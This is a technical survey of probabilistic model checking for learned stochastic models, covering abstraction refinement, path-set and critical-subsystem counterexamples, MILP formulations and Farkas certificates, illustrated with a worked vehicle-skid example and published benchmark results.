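# Probabilistic counterexamples and abstraction refinement for stochastic learned models

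## Background: probability thresholds, Markov models and abstraction

Probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a system can behave. A checker takes a model whose next state depends partly on chance and works out whether the probability of some bad outcome stays within a given limit. Realistic models usually have too many states for a direct calculation, so verifiers replace the model with a smaller one, an abstraction, in which a single state stands for many. This loses detail, so the abstraction can exceed the limit even when the original model does not. When an abstraction exceeds the limit, the verifier has to find out whether the original does too and, if it doesn't, make the abstraction more precise. Researchers first developed methods for this on models whose transition probabilities they knew exactly. Models that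 a neural network has learned from data are a newer subject and harder to handle.

### Models that return distributions

A learned stochastic model, usually a neural network, maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The simplest kind predicts a single next state and adds noise with a fixed distribution. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), for example, the next state follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the network's output and whose covariance is constant. The network in Chua, Calandra and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) outputs both a mean and a covariance for each state and action, so the spread can vary too.

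Such a covariance describes randomness in the system itself. It gives no reliable sign of where the network lacked data, and Chua and colleagues warn that far from the training data its values are arbitrary. Their remedy is an ensemble of five networks, each with its own random resample of the data, so that disagreement between the networks marks ignorance. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, write the combined prediction of B such networks as an even mixture of their Gaussians:

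$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal N\big(s' \mid \mu_b(s,a),\,\Sigma_b(s,a)\big)$$

This formula applies to a rollout (one simulated run of the learned model) that redraws the network at every step. Chua and colleagues also tried keeping one network for the whole rollout. A verifier must treat these as two different models, even though they use the same networks. In the second, the distribution over the next state depends on both the physical state and the network in use, so the state must include the network's index.

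A third design uses discrete codes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which encodes each input, such as a camera image, as a set of categorical variables z. A recurrent network maintains a summary h of the past, from which the model predicts a distribution over the next z. The state is the pair (h, z). *ARROW* (2026) borrows this design and uses 32 variables with 32 classes each, so z alone has more than 10^48 possible values. Listing the states is therefore infeasible, even though z is discrete.

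### Why the claim is a threshold

The traditional safety claim about a program is that it never reaches a bad state. That claim is almost always false for the models above. A Gaussian with noise in every direction gives some probability to every region of the state space. Dreamer's categorical variables behave similarly, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each of them to keep training stable. With 32 classes, each class has a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.03%. If some value of z represents a crash, the crash has a positive probability at every step.

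We can still ask how probable the bad outcome is. A threshold property requires the probability of reaching a bad state to be at most a given number p. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) also recommend bounding the probability of failure, rather than proving that failure never happens, for physical robots and vehicles. They cite limits of 10^-9 failures per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects. They recommend this because a proof that covers every scenario takes too much computation in a complicated environment. With Gaussian noise, no amount of computation would produce such a proof, because the claim that the system never reaches a bad state is false.

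The time span also matters. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that if the noise can take arbitrarily large values, the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unlimited time is trivially 1. Claims about such models therefore fix a number of steps. An unlimited span makes sense when runs end, for instance in a goal state that the model cannot leave.

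A learned model can also satisfy a threshold property that the real system violates, or the reverse. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an ensemble on a one-dimensional random walk and found that rollouts picking a network anew at each step greatly overstated how random the walk was. A crash probability computed from those rollouts would be wrong even if the arithmetic were correct. Abstraction and refinement cannot correct this model error, because they only determine what follows from the learned model.

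### Markov chains and reachability

In a Markov chain, each state has one probability distribution over next states. A learned stochastic model becomes a Markov chain once a controller fixes the action in every state. The following chain is small enough to solve by hand. Runs start in s0, and goal and bad are final states.

| From | to u | to v | to s0 | to goal | to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
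| s0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

u could represent a severe skid and v a mild one. The vehicle often comes back under control in s0 after either skid, but u leads to a crash five times as often as v.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The path from s0 through u to bad has probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the path through v has probability 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The reachability probability of bad is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end there. There are infinitely many such paths, because a run can return to s0 any number of times before it crashes. In each round, the run returns to s0 with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The total is therefore 0.02 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 0.02/0.85, or about 2.35%.

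Larger chains need a method that does not list paths. Write x(s) for the probability of reaching a bad state from s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

$$x(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad}\\[2pt] \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a fixed-point equation, so substituting the correct values into the right-hand side gives the same values back. In the example, x(u) = 0.20 + 0.50·x(s0) and x(v) = 0.04 + 0.50·x(s0), which gives x(s0) = 0.02 + 0.15·x(s0), so x(s0) is again 2.35%.

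That calculation relied on the unstated assumption that x(goal) = 0. The equation for that state is only x(goal) = x(goal), which any number satisfies, and putting 1 in every state solves the whole system. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, stress that the all-ones solution always exists and that the reachability probabilities are the least solution. For Markov chains, it is enough to set x to 0 in every state that cannot reach a bad one. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) proves that only one solution is then left.

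A threshold can be checked without the exact solution. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the right-hand side never exceeds the values put into it, those values are upper bounds on the true probabilities. For example, with inputs of 0.05 for s0, 0.23 for u, 0.07 for v, 0 for goal and 1 for bad, the right-hand side returns 0.029 for s0, 0.225 for u and 0.065 for v, and leaves the other two unchanged. No value increased, so the chain respects a threshold of 5%, which a reader can confirm with a few multiplications.

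### Choices and strategies

In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers a choice of actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. A strategy is a rule that resolves the choices; other names for it are scheduler, policy and adversary. Once a strategy is in place the MDP behaves as a Markov chain, so each strategy has its own reachability probability. A threshold property holds for the MDP if it holds under every strategy, which means that the highest of these probabilities must not exceed p. The equation changes in one place, where a maximum over actions enters:

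$$x(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that is not bad}$$

The required probabilities are again the least solution. There are infinitely many strategies, since a strategy may depend on the whole history of the run or choose actions at random. But in a finite MDP, some strategy that always picks the same action in the same state attains the maximum, a standard result restated in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). If the number of steps is limited, however, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

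### Abstraction by partition

A partition divides the states of the original model, called concrete states, into groups, and each group becomes one abstract state. No group may contain both bad and harmless states. For a continuous state space, the usual partition is a grid. The main drawback of a grid, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, is that the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

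The transitions of the abstraction follow from a recipe that Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, in *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, set out. Take a concrete state and one of its distributions μ, and for each group q add up the probability that μ gives to the members of q:

$$\bar\mu(q)=\sum_{s\in q}\mu(s)$$

Doing this for every distribution of every state in a group gives the choices available in the abstract state. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) build their abstractions the same way in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*.

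Grouping u and v into one abstract state E gives an abstraction that moves from s0 to E with probability 0.30 and to goal with probability 0.70. E has two possible distributions, one from u and one from v, because a run in E could be in either concrete state. This introduces a choice that the original Markov chain did not have, so the abstraction is an MDP. If the original model is already an MDP, the abstraction combines its actions with these new choices and does not distinguish between them.

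If E always behaves like u, the equation becomes x(s0) = 0.30 × (0.20 + 0.50·x(s0)), and the probability of bad is 0.06/0.85 = 7.06%. If E always behaves like v, it is 0.012/0.85 = 1.41%. Suppose the threshold is 5%. The abstraction's highest probability, 7.06%, breaches the threshold, but the true probability is only 2.35%. This threefold overestimate is due to abstraction error, the imprecision caused by grouping states. A counterexample is spurious if the concrete model cannot reproduce the breach, as here, and realizable if it can.

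The error does at least run in a safe direction. Of the 0.30 that flows from s0 into E, 0.05 belongs to u, which is one sixth. A strategy that picks u's distribution on one visit in six, at random, and v's on the others gives exactly 2.35%. The original chain is thus one of the behaviours that the abstraction allows, and a maximum over all of them cannot be lower than the true value. Dehnert and colleagues state the general result for an MDP M and a partition Q, with M/Q as the abstraction:

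$$\Pr\nolimits^{M/Q}_{\min}\le\Pr\nolimits^{M}_{\min}\le\Pr\nolimits^{M}_{\max}\le\Pr\nolimits^{M/Q}_{\max}$$

Here, an abstraction is sound if every threshold property that holds for it also holds for the concrete model, which the last inequality guarantees. With a threshold of 8%, the coarse model with E would have been enough to prove the chain safe. The lower bound can also prove a chain unsafe. With a threshold of 1%, even the most favourable strategy reaches bad with probability 1.41%, so the concrete chain must breach the threshold. For thresholds from 1.41% up to, but not including, 7.06%, the abstraction cannot settle whether the chain is safe. In one small example from Dehnert and colleagues, the abstraction gives bounds of 0 and 1, the widest possible, when the true minimum and maximum are 0.2 and 1.

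All this assumes that the distributions can be specified exactly. For a neural network, verifiers often have to use an interval MDP, which gives only a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. If the bounds come from samples, the interval model is sound only with some confidence. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves a theorem that separates this confidence from the probability that a run is safe. Suppose the interval model is sound with confidence 1 − α and its runs are safe with probability at least 1 − β. Then, with confidence at least 1 − α over the draw of the data, a random run of the concrete system is also safe with probability at least 1 − β.

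### The classical refinement loop

Refinement replaces an abstraction with a more precise one, usually by splitting abstract states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated this for systems without probabilities. The method starts by partitioning the states into coarse groups, where one group has a transition to another if any of its members does. A model checker then searches this abstraction for a violation. If there is none, the original system is correct. If the checker returns a trace to a bad state, the method replays it on the concrete system, starting with the initial states in the first group, computing which of their successors lie in the second group, and continuing along the trace. If any concrete state survives to the end, the error is real. If the set becomes empty, the trace is spurious. In that case, the last group reached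 contains some states that the replay can reach and others that have a transition to the next group, but no state that is both. Splitting the group to separate these two sets removes the trace, and the search starts again. Finding the coarsest suitable split is NP-hard, so the implementation uses a heuristic, but the splitting always terminates on a finite system. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with roughly 500 registers, three refinements were enough to expose a previously unknown bug. The method needs only a single trace both to demonstrate an error and to show where to split.

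With a threshold of 5%, the abstract trace runs from s0 through E to bad. The classical test replays this trace on the chain and would wrongly declare the breach real, because both u and v can lead to bad. The trace has a probability of 6% in the abstraction, but the two concrete paths that match it have a combined probability of only 2%. The test cannot detect this difference because it checks only whether a path exists. One trace is also not always enough to show a genuine breach. With a threshold of 2%, the chain is unsafe, but its two most likely paths to bad have a probability of 1% each, so together they only equal the limit. Exceeding it takes a third path, which returns to s0 before reaching bad.

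## Counterexamples as sets of paths

The example chain needs a third path to exceed 2%. On this path, the vehicle has a mild skid, recovers in s0 and crashes after a second skid. It adds 0.125%, which brings the total to 2.125%. Most breaches need several paths because a path's probability is a product of numbers no greater than 1 and shrinks as the run gets longer or the model branches more. One path is enough only when the threshold is very low or a single route to failure dominates. Under Gaussian noise, each individual path has probability zero, so paths can count towards a threshold only in a finite abstraction, where one abstract path stands for many concrete ones.

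Han and Katoen (2006), in *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore treat a set of paths as the counterexample. For a Markov chain and a threshold p, a path set is a finite set C of paths from the initial state to bad states such that

$$\sum_{\pi\in C}\Pr(\pi)>p$$

Each path must stop at its first bad state. Otherwise C could contain both a path and its continuation, and the sum would count the same runs twice. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, call the single most probable path the strongest evidence. They define a smallest counterexample as one with as few paths as possible and, among the sets of that size, the highest total probability. There can be more than one smallest counterexample. In the example chain, the second skid in the third path can be severe or mild, and both versions of the path have a probability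 of 0.125%.

If a chain violates the requirement "at most p", a finite set of paths is enough for a counterexample. The probabilities of all the relevant paths sum to more than p, and adding them one at a time brings the sum as close to that total as we like, so it exceeds p after finitely many paths.

### Finding the most probable paths

Efficient algorithms for finding the shortest path in a graph have existed for decades, but they add up lengths, whereas probabilities multiply. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. Han and Katoen give each transition the length

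$$w(s,s')=-\log P(s,s')$$

The length of a path is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the shortest path is the most probable one. A transition with probability 1 has length 0, and less likely transitions are longer. Before the search, the method redirects all bad states to one new final state, so the search has a single destination.

In the abstraction from the previous section, if E behaves like u, the transition from s0 to E has length 1.204 and the transition from E to bad has length 1.609, using natural logarithms. The path through both has length 2.813, which corresponds to a probability of 6%. Each detour from E to s0 and back adds 1.897 to the length, which multiplies the probability by 0.15.

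Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path. The search then continues with the second shortest, the third and so on. The number of paths required isn't known in advance, so Han and colleagues use an algorithm by Jiménez and Marzal that can stop and resume at any point. Every path to a state arrives through one of its predecessors, so the algorithm keeps one candidate path for each predecessor. This candidate is the shortest unused path to that predecessor, extended by the last transition. The algorithm picks the shortest candidate and replaces it with the next one through the same predecessor. The search ends once the probabilities of the paths found add up to more than p.

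The search returns a smallest counterexample. Suppose it stops after k paths. The first k − 1 paths have a total probability of at most p, and no other k − 1 paths have a higher total, so no set of fewer than k paths can refute the threshold. No other set of k paths has a higher total than the k most probable paths, which are the ones the search returns.

The search for paths assumes that the model violates the property. If the threshold in the example were 8%, the sum would approach 7.06% and the search would never end. A model checker therefore establishes the violation before the search begins, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*.

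Claims about learned models usually limit the number of steps, and the most probable path may exceed that limit. Han and colleagues therefore switch to the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which works through paths in order of their number of steps, and adapt the enumeration of further paths in the same way. The running time is proportional to hm + hk·log(m/n), where n is the number of states, m the number of transitions, h the step limit and k the number of paths. Of these quantities, k is the one that can become unmanageably large.

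### How the number of paths grows

The most probable paths in the abstraction are as follows.

| Path | Probability | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|
| s0, E, bad | 6% | 6% |
| one return to s0 | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| two returns | 0.135% | 7.035% |
| three returns | 0.02025% | 7.05525% |

One path refutes a threshold of 5%, two refute 6.5%, three refute 7% and four refute 7.05%. (They refute it for the abstraction. Whether the original chain can reproduce the breach needs a separate test.) After k paths the sum is

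$$\frac{0.06}{0.85}\,\big(1-0.15^{k}\big)$$

The true value for this model is 0.06/0.85. Each additional path reduces the gap between the paths' total probability and this value to 15% of its previous size, so the gap never reaches zero. As p approaches 0.06/0.85, the number of paths needed grows without limit.

Now suppose the probability must be strictly less than 0.06/0.85. The model violates this requirement because its probability equals that number, but every finite set of paths has a smaller total probability, so no finite set can demonstrate the violation. In practice, one can replace "less than p" with "at most p − ε" for some tiny ε, as Aljazzar and Leue do in *Generation of Counterexamples for Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*.

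The growth is slow in this example because few runs return to s0. Chadha and Viswanathan analyse a loop that a run leaves for the target state with probability ε in each round. Refuting a threshold of 1 − δ then takes at least log δ / log(1 − ε) paths. Since each path is one round longer than the last, the space needed to list them grows with the square of their number. Chadha and Viswanathan doubt that anyone could understand such a list as an explanation. Han and colleagues count 689 paths for a small chain whose loop repeats with probability 0.99. They print the threshold as 0.9999, but their formula gives 689 paths for 0.999 and 918 for 0.9999.

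A counterexample can also need very many paths when the model has no loops. Consider a chain of 20 stages, each with two equally likely branches that meet again before the next stage. The last stage leads to a bad state. This chain has 61 states but more than a million paths, all equally probable, and a counterexample needs 524,289 of them to exceed a threshold of 50%. The search runs in time polynomial in the number of paths k, but k can be exponential in the size of the model.

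For a published benchmark, Han and colleagues chose a leader election protocol. N processes in a ring each draw a random identity from 1 to K, and the process with the highest identity that nobody else drew becomes the leader. If every identity drawn occurs at least twice, they all draw again. Electing a leader is no failure, but it serves as the target state for counting paths. Let W be the number of draws that produce no leader. The number of paths that end in round R is then

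$$W^{R-1}\,\big(K^{N}-W\big)$$

With four processes and four identities, W is 40 out of 256 possible draws. The formula gives 216 paths for the first round, 8,640 for the second and 345,600 for the third, where each path has a probability of about 1 in 17 million. Refuting a threshold of 99% takes about 250,000 paths. In Han and colleagues' experiments with four processes, the path sets grew into the millions as the threshold approached 1, far too many for a person to read. They describe the growth as double exponential, but this overstates it because W is at most K^N, so the count is at most K^(NR), a single exponential in N and R.

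### Shorter descriptions and cheaper searches

Many of these paths differ only in how often they go round a loop. A regular expression, the notation used for text patterns, can describe them all at once. In the abstraction, the expression s0 (E s0)\* E bad covers every path to bad, because the star stands for any number of repetitions. Its probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of parts in sequence, adding those of alternatives, and using 1/(1 − r) for a repeated part with probability r. The result is 0.06 × 1/(1 − 0.15), or 7.06%. This single expression replaces an infinite list of paths and can even refute the strict requirement.

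To build such an expression, Han and colleagues take the most probable path and eliminate its intermediate states one at a time. They replace each state with direct transitions between its neighbours, labelled with expressions for the routes that ran through it. The procedure stops when the probability of the expressions for complete routes exceeds p. It doesn't guarantee the shortest expression, which is hard even to approximate.

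For leader election, the expression has K^N + 4 symbols, or 260 for four processes and four identities. That is much shorter than the list of paths but still exponential in N. Before the search, merging states that behave identically (bisimulation minimisation) reduces the expression to six symbols for any N and K. Damman (2008), in *Representing PCTL counterexamples*, recommends the same two techniques after finding exponential growth in several case studies.

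The Crowds protocol is a less artificial example. Its users hide who sent a web request by forwarding it at random through the group, and a dishonest member identifies a sender after observing that sender twice. With two honest members, one dishonest member and two sessions, merging reduces the model from 77 states to 34. The most probable path to identification has probability 1/9 (11.1%), while a single regular expression covers all such paths, with a total probability of 27.4%. The expression also shows that identification results from two observations by the dishonest member, with any number of harmless forwardings before each.

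This remedy works less well when the number of steps is limited. A starred expression includes paths that exceed the limit, so its value can be too high. Han and colleagues give a corrected calculation that sums over path lengths, but they warn that it requires a great deal of computation.

A more drastic way to remove loops is to collapse strongly connected components, the largest possible sets of states in which every state can reach every other. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) reduces the problem to a chain without cycles by replacing each component with direct transitions, whose probabilities come from a model checker. It groups together paths that differ only inside components. In a nine-state example with two components from Ábrahám and colleagues, refuting a threshold of 40% takes three paths before the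 collapse, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, but only one path afterwards, with a probability of 1/2.

Collapsing components removes detail from the counterexample. In the abstraction, s0 and E form one component, and collapsing it leaves a single transition from s0 to bad with probability 7.06%, so the skid no longer appears. Aljazzar and Leue object that once a path touches a component, the whole component enters the counterexample, and a component can be as large as the model. Collapsing also changes the number of steps, so it is unsuitable for step-limited claims. It would not simplify the 20-stage chain, which has no loops to collapse. Bisimulation minimisation would merge the two branches of every stage and leave one path, and it preserves step-limited probabilities. It looks more useful than collapsing for learned models, whose claims usually have a step limit.

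*Directed explicit state-space search in the generation of counterexamples* (Aljazzar and Leue, 2010) addresses a limitation of the methods above, which need the complete graph in memory before they list any paths. Its directed search generates states only when it reaches them, which saves memory and time by leaving parts of the model unbuilt. It chooses where to search next using an estimate of how far each state is from a bad one. The search favours the most probable failures, and its counterexamples tend to be small. Aljazzar and Leue also developed K\*, an algorithm that lists the shortest paths in order while building the graph as needed. The estimates K\* uses must never exceed the true distance. An estimate of zero everywhere is always valid but gives no guidance, so the benefit depends on how much one knows about the model.

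Ábrahám and colleagues survey two other approaches that also handle large models. One encodes the existence of a failing path with a given number of steps as a logical formula and passes it to a solver. Its basic version ignores probabilities and finds the paths with the fewest steps first, which may add little to the total probability. The other stores the model as a decision diagram, a compressed form of its transition table. After finding each path, it builds a second copy of the underlying graph to exclude that path from the next search. Because the graph doubles in size every time, the method can handle many states but not many paths.

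### Path sets for Markov decision processes

In an MDP, two paths may depend on different choices in the same situation, and then no strategy can produce both with their full probabilities. In the full abstraction, for example, E can behave like u or like v. The path from s0 through E to bad has a probability of 6% with u's distribution and 1.2% with v's. Their sum, 7.2%, is more than any strategy achieves and would wrongly refute a threshold of 7.1%.

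A counterexample for an MDP therefore consists of a strategy and a set of paths in the Markov chain that the strategy produces. In the simplest procedure, a model checker first computes a strategy that maximises the probability of reaching a bad state, and a search then lists paths in the resulting chain. In the abstraction, this strategy always picks u's distribution, so the path set is the one in the table.

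The strategy with the highest total probability of a crash does not always need the fewest paths. Suppose one action leads to a crash along a single path with probability 0.6, and another along nine paths with probability 0.1 each. The second action has the higher total, 0.9, but it needs six paths to refute a threshold of 50%, while the first action needs only one.

Computing the best strategy also requires processing the whole model, which cancels the main advantage of K\*. For very large models, Aljazzar and Leue therefore propose running K\* directly on the MDP. The search first collects paths without checking whether they are compatible, then selects the subset with the highest total that a single strategy allows. In an example that Ábrahám and colleagues work through, the threshold is 75% and the search collects eight paths. Their probabilities add up to 1.935, so the sum is not itself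 a probability. The best compatible subset has three paths with a total of 76%, and its strategy has to choose different actions on different visits to the initial state. Fixing the best strategy first would also have required three paths, with a total of 78% and the same action on every visit.

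## Counterexamples as critical subsystems

When a model has loops, the paths in a path set visit the same few states repeatedly. A critical subsystem consists of those states instead of the paths. It contains some of the model's states, including the initial state and at least one bad state. Transitions between these states keep their original probabilities, and every other transition is redirected to a sink, a new state that is not bad and that no run can leave. The subsystem is critical if its probability of reaching a bad state still exceeds the threshold p. *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2012) uses this definition and also lets a subsystem drop individual transitions between the states it keeps. Redirecting transitions to the sink can only remove ways of reaching a bad state, so the full model's probability is at least as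 high as the subsystem's and also exceeds p.

Suppose E behaves like u in the abstraction, and the subsystem keeps only s0, E and bad. The transitions to goal, with probability 0.70 from s0 and 0.30 from E, now lead to the sink. The equation for x(s0) does not change, so the probability of reaching bad is still 7.06%. This subsystem refutes every threshold below 7.06%, whereas a path set needs more and more paths as the threshold approaches that value. The subsystem also refutes the strict requirement "less than 0.06/0.85", which no finite path set can refute.

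Apart from the sink, a critical subsystem never has more states than the model. For the chain of 20 stages in the previous section, that means at most 61 states instead of more than half a million paths. But at a threshold of 50%, the critical subsystem needs all 61, because dropping a single branch state would reduce the probability to exactly 50%. An engineer learns little about the cause of a failure from a counterexample that consists of the whole model, even if it is short.

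A subsystem with a loop contains runs of every length, so for a claim limited to h steps, each state must also record how many steps the run has taken. This creates up to h + 1 copies of every state. The definition then applies unchanged, but the subsystem may contain many copies of the same state of the learned model's abstraction.

### Finding the smallest subsystem

Different subsystems can refute the same threshold. In the original chain, where u and v are separate, two subsystems refute a threshold of 1%. The subsystem containing s0, u and bad reaches bad with probability 1.03%, and the one containing s0, v and bad reaches it with probability 1.14%. The direct paths through u and v are equally likely, but the second probability is higher because runs return to s0 more often from v than from u, which gives them more chances to reach bad.

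Wimmer and colleagues find a smallest subsystem with a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first discard every state that a run cannot reach or that cannot lead to a bad state. Each remaining state s has a variable k(s), which is 1 if the subsystem keeps s and 0 if not, and a variable x(s) between 0 and 1 for the probability of reaching a bad state from s inside the subsystem. The program is

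$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s}k(s)-\tfrac12\,x(s_0)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x(s_0)>p\\
& x(s)=k(s) && \text{if } s \text{ is bad}\\
& x(s)\le k(s) && \text{if } s \text{ is not bad}\\
& x(s)\le\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x(s') && \text{if } s \text{ is not bad}
\end{aligned}$$

If the program drops a state s, then k(s) = 0, which forces x(s) to 0. The state then contributes nothing to its predecessors, as if their transitions to it led to the sink. The last constraint stops the solver from overstating the probability of a state it keeps. This works only because the first step has removed goal. Otherwise, the solver could choose any value for it, as in the background section.

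The term −½·x(s0) makes the solver choose the most probable of the smallest subsystems. It never makes the solver add a state just to gain probability, because an extra state raises the objective by 1 and the gain lowers it by at most ½. The program therefore returns s0, v and bad at a threshold of 1%, but has to keep all four relevant states at 2%.

Wimmer and colleagues tested this on the Crowds protocol and on leader election in a ring of four processes. They compared the results with those of an earlier heuristic that builds a subsystem by local search.

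| Model | States | Threshold | Smallest subsystem | Heuristic's subsystem | Time for smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, 5 nodes, 4 rounds | 3,515 | 9% | 72 | 94 | 4.9 s |
| Crowds, 5 nodes, 6 rounds | 18,817 | 9% | 72 | 145 | 23.5 s |
| Crowds, 5 nodes, 8 rounds | 68,740 | 9% | 72 | 198 | 146 s |
| Leader election, 5 identities | 1,889 | 50% | 946 | 1,050 | 2.8 s |
| Leader election, 6 identities | 3,902 | 50% | 1,953 | 2,103 | 5.9 s |

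In Crowds, the smallest subsystem stays at 72 states while the model grows almost twentyfold. Leader election is much less compressible because it spreads its probability evenly over many draws, so refuting a 50% threshold takes about half of the model.

The times are for the commercial solver CPLEX on up to 16 threads, and they depend on extra constraints. These constraints never rule out a smallest subsystem, but they help the solver discard dead ends sooner. One of them requires every kept state except the initial one to have a kept predecessor. For leader election with five identities, constraints that encode full reachability cut the processor time from more than two hours to under five seconds. The same constraints made solving the six-round Crowds model several times slower. The table shows the best combination for each model. A user would not know this combination in advance but could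 run several in parallel.

Running time also depends on the threshold. On the six-round Crowds model, the solver did not finish within the two-hour limit at thresholds of 23% and above, although the subsystems it had found by then were within 8% of the smallest possible size. At thresholds of 35% and above, the heuristic also ran out of time and returned no subsystem.

### Strategies and program commands

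For an MDP, the program must choose a strategy as well as a subsystem. Wimmer and colleagues add a variable c(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the strategy picks action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Two constraints replace the last one above:

$$k(s)=\sum_a c(s,a),\qquad x(s)\le\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x(s')+\big(1-c(s,a)\big)\ \text{ for every } a$$

The first constraint gives each kept state exactly one action. In the second, an action the strategy does not pick adds 1 to the right-hand side, so the constraint has no effect. Because the solver chooses the strategy and the states together, it can pick a strategy with a lower crash probability if that strategy needs fewer states. In the abstraction, the solver must pick u's distribution for any threshold of 1.41% or more, because v's distribution gives a crash probability of at most 1.41%.

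In an MDP, a strategy may be able to go round a loop forever, even if another action in the loop leads to a bad state. The constraints above would then wrongly let x be 1 throughout the loop, although the run never reaches a bad state. The program needs either an extra condition for such loops or an assumption that rules them out. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, assume that under every strategy each state can reach one of two final states. Standard preprocessing can bring any MDP into this form.

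Even a small set of states can be hard to interpret if a program of a few lines generated the model. Engineers often describe an MDP by guarded commands, each with a condition on the variables and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. In *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013), the counterexample is a set of commands that can breach the threshold by itself. The integer program has a 0/1 variable for each command and minimises the total weight of the selected commands. A transition can carry probability only if every command that contributes to it is selected.

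This problem is also NP-hard, and the computation often exceeded its time limit. *CEGAR for Computing High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Systems* (Korzeniewski, 2014) computes the command set on an abstraction, which it refines as needed. The result is still a smallest set for the full model. This method was several orders of magnitude faster than the direct program in some experiments and slower in others.

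*Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) presents a related tool, Brutus, which works on the proof obligations of a probabilistic program. To explain a failed proof, Brutus looks for a part of the program that is enough to cause the failure, but it selects only assertions and similar statements.

A neural network has no commands, but the same optimisation works with other labels. *SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that accepts any labelling of the states and minimises the number of labels in the subsystem. In an abstraction of a learned model, for example, each label could cover all grid cells in one range of speeds, and the counterexample would then involve a few such ranges.

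### Farkas certificates

To confirm that a subsystem is critical, a reader must compute its reachability probability, which Funke and colleagues describe as just as hard as checking the original model. They therefore attach a list of numbers that the reader can use to prove the breach with simple arithmetic.

The construction starts from the opposite case. If an MDP respects the threshold, some numbers z(s) with z(s0) ≤ p pass the test for upper bounds from the background section. If the MDP breaches the threshold, no such numbers exist. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem from 1902, one system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when a certain other system has one. In this case, the other system asks for a non-negative number y(s, a) for every non-final state and each of its actions such that

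$$\sum_a y(t,a)\le\delta(t)+\sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\,P(s,a,t)\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\,P(s,a,\text{bad})>p$$

Here δ(t) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for every other state. We can read y(s, a) as the expected number of times a run takes action a in state s. The first inequality requires that a run leaves a state no more often than it starts there or enters it. The sum in the second inequality is the probability that a run moves into bad.

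For the abstraction and a threshold of 7%, one certificate gives 1.17 to s0, 0.351 to u's distribution in E and 0 to v's distribution. Three checks confirm it:

- for s0, 1.17 ≤ 1 + 0.50 × 0.351 = 1.1755
- for E, 0.351 ≤ 0.30 × 1.17 = 0.351
- for bad, 0.20 × 0.351 = 0.0702 > 0.07

The nonzero entries also mark a subsystem, which here consists of s0 and E with u's distribution, together with bad. Funke and colleagues prove in general that a set of states and actions reaches bad with at least a given probability if and only if some certificate for that probability has all its nonzero entries in the set. The smallest subsystem therefore corresponds to a certificate with the most zeros.

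Wimmer and colleagues conjectured that the smallest-subsystem problem is NP-complete for Markov chains, and Funke and colleagues proved this, even for chains without cycles. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the problem unless P = NP. Adding a step counter removes the cycles from any model, so limiting the number of steps does not make the problem easy. For trees, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time by working up from the leaves and recording the highest probability that each state achieves with one kept state, with two, and so on. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier, 2021) extends the analysis to models that resemble trees or paths.

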